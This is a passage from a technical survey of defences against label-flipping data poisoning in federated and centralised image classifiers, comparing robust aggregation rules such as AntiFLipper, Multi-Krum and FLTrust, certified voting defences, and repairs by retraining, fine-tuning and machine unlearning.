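Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, ask every client for one extra number, the global model's accuracy on the client's own labels. If most clients are honest, the model should disagree with false labels, so malicious clients should report lower accuracy. The server gives all clients equal trust at first, adding up to 1. In each round, it compares client $j$'s accuracy $A_j$ with the average $\bar A$ and updates the client's trust $\tau_j$:

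$$\tau_j \leftarrow \tau_j \pm 0.1\,(\bar A - A_j)^2.$$

The sign is negative for clients below the average and positive for the others. The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as weights when it averages the clients' models. From the third round on, it counts how often each client's trust is below 0.0005 and permanently excludes a client after the sixth time.

The paper compares the method with eight others. In every test, 40% of the clients were malicious and swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. The MNIST tests used 100 clients and 200 rounds, and the CIFAR-10 tests used 20 clients and 100 rounds. The accuracies below are averages over all rounds, including the early ones, so they are not the accuracies of the finished models. The last two columns give the time the server took to combine the updates in each round,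 for IID data.

| Method | MNIST, IID | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, uneven | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.36% | 3.58% | 70.13% | 56.01% | 9.4 ms | 54 ms |
| FedAvg | 51.85% | 53.99% | 47.21% | 50.95% | 4.6 ms | 51 ms |
| Median | 96.10% | 95.67% | 63.90% | 60.93% | 12.0 ms | 660 ms |
| Trimmed mean | 96.18% | 95.61% | 63.77% | 59.66% | 12.9 ms | 642 ms |
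| FLAME | 97.44% | 97.03% | 67.30% | 37.77% | 45.6 ms | 1,490 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 97.45% | 96.74% | 32.86% | 44.08% | 15.6 ms | 687 ms |
| LFighter | 97.45% | 96.76% | 69.96% | 64.58% | 119.7 ms | 468 ms |
| Tolpegin's PCA | 97.45% | 96.80% | 70.28% | 53.58% | 160.9 ms | 355 ms |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06% | 96.77% | 70.09% | 68.23% | 3.0 ms | 48 ms |

FoolsGold's 0.36% is far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the model must have learned the swapped labels almost perfectly. Rahman and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's collapse on uneven MNIST data to differences between honest clients, but it did even worse when the MNIST data were IID. Jebreel and colleagues' explanation, that FoolsGold penalises honest MNIST updates because they are so alike, fits both results better.

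Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it removed more honest updates than malicious ones. It compares whole updates, which barely show the effect of false labels in a network as large as ResNet18. FLAME lost 30 points and Tolpegin's PCA lost 17 when the CIFAR-10 data became uneven, probably because the honest updates spread out and no longer formed one clear cluster.

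AntiFLipper's 3.7-point lead over LFighter on uneven CIFAR-10 data may be due to chance. When Rahman and colleagues had clients check only 10% of their data, AntiFLipper's accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 data rose from 70.1% to 74.8%, although checking less data should not improve a detector. If both figures are averages over rounds, differences of 4 or 5 points may be ordinary variation between runs.

The speed comparison can also be misleading. AntiFLipper moves work from the server to the clients, whose computation rises by about 11% if they check all their data. It is slightly faster than FedAvg because it soon averages 40% fewer updates.

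In these tests, AntiFLipper excluded every malicious client and no honest one, by round 11 on MNIST and round 18 on CIFAR-10. But the attack gave every malicious client entirely false labels, and swapping one class lowers a client's accuracy much less. Suppose the model has 90% accuracy on honest labels and 40 of 100 clients relabel one of ten equally sized classes. Those 40 clients report about 81% accuracy, against an average of 86.4% across all clients. Their trust starts at 0.01 and falls by only about 0.0003 per round, so it takes roughly 35 rounds to reach the threshold. An honest client whose accuracy is always 5.4 points below average, perhaps because its photographs are darker, would lose trust at the same rate.

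The method also depends on clients reporting their accuracy truthfully. A malicious client can avoid the penalty by reporting an average accuracy, and several clients that report very high accuracy can make honest ones look bad. Rahman and colleagues therefore assume that protected software on each client's device measures and sends the accuracy. They describe this software as a condition for using the method that the algorithm itself does not provide.

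### Honest clients excluded by mistake

A detection rate means little without the rate at which the same detector excludes honest clients. The table gives both rates for the tests where both were reported.

| Method and test | Malicious, detected | Honest, wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LFighter, CIFAR-10, IID | All clients | None |
| AntiFLipper, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | All clients | None |
| Peer-relative screening, moderately uneven data | 95.8% of updates | 9.7% of updates |
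| Peer-relative screening, very uneven data | 88.6% of updates | 23.1% of updates |
| Peer-relative screening, no attack | – | 10.1% of updates |
| BaFFLe, semantic backdoors | Up to 100% | Under 5% |

The perfect scores come from IID or moderately uneven data. Of the tests described here, only the peer-relative test was run on very uneven data, and about half of the updates it rejected were honest. An average round included two malicious clients and eight honest ones, and the server rejected about 1.8 updates from each group.

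When attackers are rarer, honest clients account for a larger share of the rejected updates. If 1% of clients were malicious and the rates for moderately uneven data still held, about 91% of the rejected updates would come from honest clients. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a client is malicious.

Counting rejections over many rounds helps if the screening rejects honest clients at random, but it may reject the same ones every time. A rejection rate of 23.1% could mean that each honest client lost about a quarter of its updates, or that nine of the 40 honest clients never contributed. Shrestha and Joshi say their figures do not show which honest clients the screening rejected. The final trust scores separated honest and malicious clients almost completely, which suggests that few honest clients looked malicious throughout.

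Excluding honest clients by mistake can also help the attacker. Suppose three honest clients and one malicious client hold equal numbers of source-class examples, so the relabelled share is 25%. If the server misses the malicious client and excludes two honest ones, the share rises to 50%. Before excluding anyone, an operator should check which clients hold each class and how much of that class's data would remain.

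In a federation of banks, the operator can ask a flagged member to check its labels before deciding whether to exclude it. This is rarely practical with millions of phones. A server can instead reduce a suspicious client's weight without excluding it. Shrestha and Joshi tested this by using trust scores only as weights. The server accepted every malicious update, yet the model reached 96.4% accuracy on very uneven data, compared with 95.3% when the server also rejected updates.

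## Limiting the influence of relabelled data

A defender can reduce the damage from a label swap without identifying who caused it. A federated server can combine updates with a rule that limits each client's influence, or weight each update by how closely it matches one the server computes on trusted data. A defender with spare computing power can train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. For some of these votes, the defender can prove how many false labels would be needed to change the result.

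### Median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum

Suppose five clients send updates for a model with only two parameters. Raising the first makes the model more likely to predict the source class, and the second is unrelated to the swap. Client 5 has relabelled its data.

| Client | Source-class parameter | Other parameter | Multi-Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 | +0.12 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
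| 3 | +0.08 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | +0.11 | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| 5 (malicious) | −0.90 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The plain average of the source-class parameter is −0.098, so client 5 alone reverses the direction of training. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both cancel the attack. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, here +0.10. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, which gives +0.097.

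Multi-Krum compares whole updates. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, the server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives client $k$ the score

$$s(k) = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_k$. It then averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each score adds up two distances. If $m=3$, the server keeps clients 2, 3 and 5, and the source-class parameter changes by −0.23, more than twice as far in the wrong direction as under plain averaging.

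Client 5 passes because its other parameter is typical, and differences in that parameter account for most of the distance between clients. If the server had compared only the source-class parameter, it would have excluded client 5. A real network has far more parameters that the swap barely affects, which may be why results for Multi-Krum vary so much. In CIFAR-10 tests, Multi-Krum kept the attack success rate at 0.7% in the study by Kirilenko and colleagues but did worse than plain averaging in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

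The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so unrelated parameters cannot hide the attack in this way. They have other weaknesses, which appear when the five values of the source-class parameter change:

| Situation | Five values | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malicious clients | −0.90, −0.90, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 | −0.30 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| One malicious client, small change | −0.30, −0.20, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
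| No attack, one client has the class | −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.90 | +0.16 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

In the first row, the trimmed mean drops only one value from each end, so one of the two malicious values remains. A server that uses a trimmed mean needs a reasonable estimate of how many clients are malicious.

The second row is closer to what a label swap does in a large network, where it changes many weights slightly. Suppose the malicious client's value would have been 0 with honest labels but is −0.20 with false ones. Without the attack, the median and average would both have been 0. Because −0.20 lies within the honest range, neither robust rule treats it as extreme, and both move further towards the attacker's goal than the plain average does. Such shifts can add up across weights and rounds when they are in the same direction.

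In the third row, only one honest client has source-class examples. Both rules discard its update as extreme, and the model never learns the class. Non-IID data can therefore cause the same loss of source-class recall as an attack.

Zhang and colleagues list balanced IID data as an assumption of the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum. Their benchmark gives some indication of what happens when that assumption fails. The figures below are averages over seven attacks on MNIST, with clients reporting after every gradient step. Only one of the seven is label flipping, so the table is better evidence about accuracy on non-IID data than about protection from a label swap.

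| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.2% | 94.7% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Median | 95.4% | 74.9% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Krum | 94.5% | 75.7% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.4% | 81.6% | 11.8% | 44.4% |
| FLTrust | 97.4% | 89.5% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

The median lost about 20 points of accuracy on non-IID data, while plain averaging lost half a point. The trimmed mean kept its accuracy but hardly reduced the attacks' success. When clients took several local steps before reporting, the losses fell to 6 points for the median and 3 for Multi-Krum.

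Norm clipping, which caps the length of each update, does little against relabelling alone. Jebreel and colleagues found that the honest and relabelled versions of a client's whole update had almost the same length, so a cap would have affected both about equally. Across all MNIST settings in the benchmark, attacks succeeded on average 75.6% of the time with norm clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging.

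### FLTrust

FLTrust uses a trusted set to decide how much each update should count. In each round, the server trains a copy of the global model on its trusted set and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a trust score based on the cosine similarity between the two updates:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

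A client whose update points the same way as the server's scores 1, one at an angle of 60° scores 0.5, and one at 90° or more scores 0. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{r+1} = \theta_r + \frac{\sum_k s_k\,\dfrac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

Rescaling removes any advantage clients would get from multiplying their updates. The formula also doesn't use the number of examples clients claim to have, so they gain nothing by inflating it.

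Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated their sketch experiment with FLTrust, using the same clients and false labels as in the FedAvg runs. The server's trusted set had 1,000 sketches, 100 from each class. Without an attack, FLTrust was as accurate as FedAvg and took about 6% more time.

| Relabelled share of circles | Malicious clients | Average trust, honest | Average trust, malicious | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust |
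|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 1 of 10 | 0.387 | 0.234 | 9.8% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 21.4% | 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.285 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 64.3% | 3 of 10 | 0.413 | 0.227 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | – | 0.230 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

With 64.3% of the circles relabelled, FLTrust reduced the attack success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%, or four circles out of 500, compared with three when there was no attack. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so none was excluded. Weighting all clients equally would have lowered the malicious clients' weight from 34.3% to 30%, and the trust scores lowered it to 19%.

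When every client was malicious, FLTrust only delayed the attack. The attack success rate passed 80% in round 9, compared with round 7 under FedAvg, and ended at 97.8% under both. At least 64% of each client's data still had correct labels, so the poisoned updates were similar enough to the server's update to keep positive scores. The server's update affects only the scores and lengths of the clients' updates unless every score is zero, so in this run the average never included the update computed from the trusted set, which contained correctly labelled circles.

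This is limited evidence that FLTrust stops label swaps. The attacks at 2.2% and 21.4% had already failed under FedAvg, so FLTrust made a difference in only one run. The attack in that run had only partly succeeded under FedAvg, so a modest loss of weight may have been enough to stop it. The attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. The trusted set also came from the same distribution as the test sketches, which Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge favours the defence. A bank's trusted set might contain last year's account takeovers, and honest clients with newer kinds of takeover in their data could then receive low scores.

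The clients in this experiment also trained only the output layer, where a label swap is most visible. The 0.41° turn that Jebreel and colleagues measured in a whole ResNet18 update can change its cosine with any other update by at most 0.007, which would barely affect the trust score. Even if that measurement overstates how much the other layers dilute the swap's effect, a server that trains the whole network may get better results by computing trust scores from the output layer. FLTrust's results also varied widely between runs in the FEMNIST test by Kirilenko and colleagues.

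### Certificates from randomised labels

A certified defence attaches a number to each prediction. If someone changed no more than that many training labels, the prediction is unaffected, whichever labels they chose.

The first such defence for individual predictions came from Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. With two classes, it works as if the defender made many copies of the training set, flipped each label in each copy with probability $q$, trained a model on every copy and took a majority vote. The random flips blur the difference between the original labels and the attacker's version, so a few deliberate changes can shift the vote only slightly. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, the result cannot change as long as the number of altered labels $r$ satisfies

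$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $q=0.3$, a vote of 99.9% certifies 8 flips, and a vote of 99.9999% certifies 18. To certify 100 flips with this formula, the losing class would have to receive less than about one vote in $10^{30}$, a share too small to verify by training a sample of models.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the sampling by using a linear model fitted by least squares to fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote directly, and the certificate has no sampling error. The features have to come from other data or from training without labels, because false labels could otherwise distort them.

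One test used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. An attacker who could choose different labels to flip for each test image could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 flips. The smoothed model's predictions were correct and certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, predictions for at least half of the test images were correct and certified against up to 175 flips.

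The certificate covers label swaps among many other attacks, but 175 flips is only 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 class. A swap large enough to overturn the whole class would usually need far more flips than the certificate covers. The figure of "half of the test images" is an average over all ten classes, so a source class could have hardly any certified images. A defender should compute certified accuracy for each class separately.

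### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtained larger certificates by limiting how many models a false label can affect. The method divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each and predicts the class with the most votes. The version that defends against changed labels assigns each example to a part based on its input and not its label, so changing one label affects only one model.

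Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction is safe against

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed labels. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list of classes, because ties go to the earlier class. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph and the result is 620 for "airplane", 210 for "bird" and 170 for other classes. "Airplane" comes first in the list, so the certificate is $(620-210)/2 = 205$. If an attacker changes 205 labels and each change moves a vote from "airplane" to "bird", both classes have 415 votes and the tie goes to "airplane". One more change could make "bird" the winner.

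The guarantee also applies to labels that someone may already have altered. If at most 205 of the labels used to train the 1,000 models were false, training on the correct labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction could still be wrong, because models trained on correct labels also make mistakes.

Each model has few labels to learn from, so Levine and Feizi let all the models share features learned from the whole dataset without using its labels. The guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has altered the inputs, a condition that label swaps meet by definition. The table gives the number of label flips at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

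| Dataset | Models | Certified flips | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

A vote among $k$ models can certify at most $k/2$ flips, so larger certificates need more models, each trained on fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 models raised the certificate from 25 flips to 392 and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Training took about 20 seconds per model, or five and a half hours for all 1,000 on a single GPU, plus the time to learn the shared features. The 392 flips are more than twice what Rosenfeld and colleagues certified, and equal 7.8% of one class. The traffic-sign dataset has 43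 classes with an average of about 900 images each, so 176 flips are about 19% of an average-sized class.

Rare classes limit how many models can usefully be trained. If a bank spreads 1,000 account takeovers at random over 1,000 parts, about 37% of the parts will contain none, and the models trained on those parts are very unlikely to vote for "account takeover". Even if every other model votes correctly, the certificate covers only about 130 flips. With 200 models, nearly every part would contain some takeovers, but the certificate could not cover more than 100 flips.

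Voting may withstand many more false labels than its certificate guarantees. The certificate assumes that each false label is enough to make one model vote for the wrong class, but a part with 20% of its source-class labels changed may still produce a good model. Voting may also help with networks that memorise false labels. When 20% of the source class is relabelled, such a network can misclassify about a fifth of that class. If 101 such networks made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, by the same binomial calculation as for 101 neighbours. Real models share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. If more than half of the source class were relabelled, most parts would contain more false labels than correct ones for that class, and voting would increase the error.

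Levine and Feizi's general method, which also allows for altered inputs, certifies much less. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, it covers nine added or removed images at 70.2% accuracy. Relabelling an image counts as removing one and adding another, so nine changes cover only four relabelled images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), such votes also protect against trigger-based backdoors, as long as the trigger would not already fool a model trained on clean data.

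Later research has tried to get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each part to train several models. Each model then trains on more data, but one false label can affect several votes. There may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if they use the most data-efficient learner. This depends on an unproven conjecture, and the constant factor could be large in practice.

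### Voting among groups of clients

The same idea works in federated training, with clients in place of examples. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines their predictions by vote. A malicious client can completely corrupt its own group's model, for example by scaling up its update, but it can change only that group's vote. If the correct class leads by at least $2m$ votes after allowing for ties, $m$ malicious clients cannot change the result. With 20 groups and a vote of 16 to 3, the lead is 13, so the result is safe against up to six malicious clients.

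Groups made at random can differ greatly when clients' data are non-IID, and a group with no source-class examples is likely to vote wrongly on that class. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) try to give every group a similar mix of data. Each client trains for one epoch and sends its update to the server, which uses the updates to sort clients by type and then builds groups with one client of each type.

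They tested this with 100 clients, each holding two of the ten classes in MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. There were five types of client, and the clients were normally split into 20 groups of five. The table shows how many malicious clients the vote could withstand on MNIST while keeping certified accuracy above each level, with 50 training images per client.

| Certified accuracy above | Mixed groups | Random groups |
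|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 clients | 2 clients |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, mixed groups withstood up to about twice as many malicious clients as random groups. The sorting failed in one of ten trials at two of the four data sizes. This made certified accuracy lower and less consistent, though it was still higher than with random groups. Nakada and colleagues computed these certificates from vote margins in training without malicious clients. Their experiments with real attacks used triggers and scaled updates, not label swaps.

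Only 20 of the 100 clients in these groups hold the source class, one per group, so a malicious client among them could relabel every source-class example in its group. To win the vote, the attacker would need about ten of those 20 clients, which is only 10% of all clients.

The certificate also takes the groups as given. Nakada and colleagues note that a client could manipulate its first update to influence the type it is assigned. If this also changed how the server grouped other clients, one malicious client might affect several groups, and the margin rule would no longer give a full guarantee. Random grouping avoids this problem because it uses only clients' identifiers.

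*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler vote for detecting network intrusions. Each of three clients trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, and the server combined all 300 trees into one forest. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels, from "attack" to "benign" and vice versa. The combined forest's accuracy never fell more than 0.02 percentage points below its original 99.96%, because the 200 trees from the other two clients outvoted that client's 100.

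The malicious client cannot change the result of the vote on any input that at least 151 of the 200 honest trees classify correctly. Fewer might do so for a kind of attack that appears mostly in that client's data. The server must also fix the number of trees per client, or a dishonest client could send more. Muallem and colleagues ran one simulation and measured performance across all kinds of attack traffic combined, so their results do not show whether performance was worse on any one kind.

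The malicious client flipped 60% of its labels, yet its own forest still had 84.3% accuracy, which is harder to explain. If the flips were random, as described, most labels on both kinds of traffic were false, and the forest should have been wrong most of the time. The client may have flipped fewer labels than stated, which would make the test easier to pass.

### Choosing a method

A server with a trusted set that covers every class and resembles the clients' data can start with FLTrust. It should keep some of the trusted examples out of training to measure source-class recall. In centralised training, an organisation can add its verified examples to the training data, though a few hundred will not outnumber thousands of false labels.

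Without trusted data, the defender needs an upper bound on how many clients or labels could be malicious. If clients hold similar data, the median is a reasonable choice because it needs only an honest majority, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers. All three are risky when only a few clients have an important class. Voting among groups is then safer, provided most groups include honest clients with that class. The bound should apply to the clients that have the source class, since five malicious clients out of 100 could be five of the only eight that have it.

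Voting also needs more computation, because every model must run for each prediction. In centralised training, this may be practical if the models share one set of features and differ only in a small final layer. A federation that uses secure aggregation cannot run FLTrust, the median or Multi-Krum in their usual form, because they need individual updates. It can still divide clients into random groups and combine the updates securely within each group, as long as the groups are large enough to protect their members' privacy.

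## Repairing a model after a swap is found

The most reliable repair is to correct the false labels and retrain the model. If retraining is impractical, the defender can return to an earlier version of the model, fine-tune the current one on verified examples, or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of chosen training examples without full retraining. The table lists repairs roughly from most to least certain.

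| Repair | What the defender must know | Cost | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels and retrain | Nearly all the false labels, and the true ones | A full training run | How many false labels remain |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the false labels entered training | Whatever the model has learned since | Whether the checkpoint already contains the error |
| Fine-tune on verified examples | A trusted set that covers every class | A short training run | Recall on the target class and the other classes |
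| Machine unlearning | Usually some of the false labels | From minutes to most of a training run | Predictions on new inputs and on the relabelled examples |

Whichever repair they choose, the defender should finish with the confusion-matrix test, using trusted examples that played no part in the repair.

### Deleting examples or correcting them

Deleting a relabelled example removes a false label. Correcting it also adds a true one. If $r$ is the relabelled share before the repair and $\alpha$ is now the fraction of relabelled examples that the defender has identified, the share afterwards is

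$$r_{\text{delete}} = \frac{r(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha r}, \qquad r_{\text{correct}} = r(1-\alpha).$$

For a swap that relabelled 60% of the source class, this gives:

| Relabelled examples identified | Share after deletion | Share after correction | Source-class examples left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 30% | 51% | 42% | 82% |
| 50% | 43% | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | 23% | 12% | 52% |
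| 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

If 30% of the swapped examples are identified, false labels remain in the majority when those examples are deleted but not when they are corrected. By the one-half threshold, only the corrected dataset would produce a model that recognises most of the source class. A network that memorises would do badly on both datasets, misclassifying roughly 51% of the class after deletion and 42% after correction. Deletion also shrinks the class, and would remove it entirely after a complete one-way swap.

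Deleting a suspect example is safer than correcting its label when the defender is unsure of the true label, because a mistake loses one good example instead of creating a new false label. Deletion also helps when every false label came from one annotator. The defender can delete everything that person labelled, which removes even the false labels that nobody has found, but also loses the annotator's honest work.

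Deleting only some of the poisoned data can make the problem worse. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds points whose effects nearly cancel out, then triggers the attack by asking the developer to remove some of them. Their attack targets single test examples and leaves labels correct, but it is a good reason to retest the model after any deletion.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

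A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Suppose a bank updates its model every month and the false labels first arrived in month 10 of 12. The bank can restore the checkpoint from month 9 and repeat only the last three months of training, with corrected labels. In federated training, the equivalent checkpoint is the global model saved just before the malicious client joined.

The swap is hard to date. Running the confusion-matrix test on each saved copy of the model shows when the error became visible, but false labels may have entered the training data earlier without yet changing many predictions. If possible, the date should come from access logs or annotators' records, with the test as a second check.

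If the false labels were in the data from the start of a single training run, every checkpoint was trained on them. An early checkpoint may still work better than the final model, because networks can memorise false labels late in training. But it won't help if most of the source class has the target label, because it will have learned the swap as the general rule.

### Fine-tuning on verified examples

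The defender can also train the damaged model further on examples with trustworthy labels. Correct labels change the model most where it is badly wrong, so a few hundred examples can have a large effect at first.

The trusted set has to include every class, especially the target class. A model fine-tuned only on airplanes can lower the loss by predicting "airplane" for every input. A small set is also easy to memorise, so it is sensible to use few training steps or train only the last layer, and to stop when recall on a held-out part of the set stops rising.

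In one test in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), 1,250 altered images lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 69.6%. Fine-tuning for ten epochs on the data without those images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained from scratch. The fine-tuning took about a tenth of the computation of the initial training, which had run for 100 epochs.

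The same treatment generally failed against attacks on specific test images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the altered images had moved the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, and they found support for this in a simple linear model. A label swap should be easier to reverse, because correctly labelled airplanes directly counteract the "bird" labels. This is an inference, since their main experiments altered images or text rather than relabelling one class as another.

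### Unlearning when only part of the swap is known

Machine unlearning began as a way to delete people's private data from trained models. The usual standard for that task is a model retrained without the deleted data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that this standard fails when the developer has identified only some of the bad data, because retraining on the remaining data, which still includes bad examples, teaches the model the same error again.

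One of their two tests, interclass confusion, is a two-way swap. They exchanged the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images in all, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. After the swap, the labels no longer indicated which of the two classes an image belonged to. In the other test, they planted a trigger in 1% of the images. In both tests, they gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the altered examples, chosen at random, and measured accuracy on new images from the affected classes or with the trigger.

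Retraining without the known bad examples worked steadily better against the swap as the developer knew more of them. This agrees with the deletion formula, which gives a relabelled share that falls from 50% to 47% when 10% of the false labels are known, to 33% when half are, and to 17% when 80% are. Retraining did not help against the trigger until the developer knew more than 80% of the altered images. No method worked well against both attacks when the developer knew 80% or less.

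According to *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), the damage from leftover altered examples depends on how much they have in common. A few images with the same trigger are enough to teach the model the whole pattern again, whereas errors with less in common do damage more nearly in proportion to their number.

The table shows the side effects of each method that Goel and colleagues tested. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the eight CIFAR-10 classes whose labels were not swapped, averaged over all the known fractions.

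| Method | How it works | Average time | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the known bad examples | 49.9 min | +0.4 points |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the remaining data | 10.5 min | +0.8 |
| SCRUB | Alternates between unlearning the known bad examples and preserving the rest | 16.9 min | −3.3 |
| Bad Teacher | Makes outputs on the known bad examples random | 33.2 min | +0.2 |
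| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Shrinks the parameters that matter most to the known bad examples | 1.8 min | −1.6 |

SSD removed the trigger when only 10% of the altered images were known, but had no effect on the label swap. The trigger depended heavily on a few parameters, which SSD could shrink, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. *Potion*, a refinement of SSD by Schoepf and Foster (2024), reduced the average loss of accuracy when removing triggers from 5.7% to 1.4%. Schoepf and colleagues later found that it too fails when the bad examples have less in common. Good results on triggers therefore don't show that a method will work on a label swap.

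Fine-tuning repaired the swap better than SCRUB did and took about a fifth as much compute as retraining. It used all the remaining data, including the false labels, so a defender who fine-tunes on a trusted set might do better still.

These experiments assume that the developer does not know how the data was manipulated, so the methods delete or suppress bad examples and never correct them. A developer who has confirmed a label swap does know, and may be able to correct the labels instead. The experiments also assume that the known examples are a random sample of the bad ones. If the developer found them all by investigating one annotator, they may be poor evidence of what other annotators did.

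Knowing all the bad data does not guarantee a successful repair either. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods every altered example and up to 10% of the original training compute. None could undo every kind of poisoning the researchers tested. In the CIFAR-10 test above, SCRUB raised accuracy from the damaged model's 69.6% to 84.2%, but retraining only the last layers from scratch lowered it to 43.3%.

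### Newer unlearning methods

Later work has improved on these results but has not settled whether unlearning can repair a label swap. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 models trained with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels, all of them known. Several methods raised test accuracy but left the attack success rate high, and two others preserved accuracy but left it close to 100%.

REM, a method from Schoepf and colleagues, adds spare neurons to the damaged network and makes the original part forget the known false labels. It then retrains the network on all the data, sending the known bad examples through one shared group of spare neurons. These neurons are meant to absorb the error, including error from bad examples that nobody has found. The developer then deletes the spare neurons.

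In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 altered images, a model repaired with REM gave the true label for 81.2% of those images, compared with 53.6% after retraining without the altered images that were known and 35.3% with no repair. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 90% in all three cases. These figures are averages across random errors, two-class swaps and triggers, with 10% to 100% of the altered images known, so they don't show how well REM repairs swaps alone. The swap was also mild, since 1,000 images are a tenth of the training images in two CIFAR-10 classes, and the 81.2% was measured on training images, not new ones.

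Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, deal with a defender who no longer has the training data. For an airplane → bird swap, the defender would collect some new pictures of airplanes, label them "bird", and briefly fine-tune the damaged model on them to make the error worse. If this changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$, the repaired model is

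$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{proxy}} - \theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Mozafari and colleagues report that this recovers much of the accuracy lost to label noise, including noise that maps one class to another. They count it as an advantage that the method needs no clean data. For a label swap this matters less, because anyone who can pick out airplanes to mislabel could also label them correctly and fine-tune on them in the ordinary way. The subtraction could also lower the bird score for real birds, so target-class recall needs checking as well.

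Partial knowledge of the corrupted data remains a problem in the most recent work. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes corrective unlearning as harder when less of the corrupted data has been identified, and retraining as no longer the gold standard.

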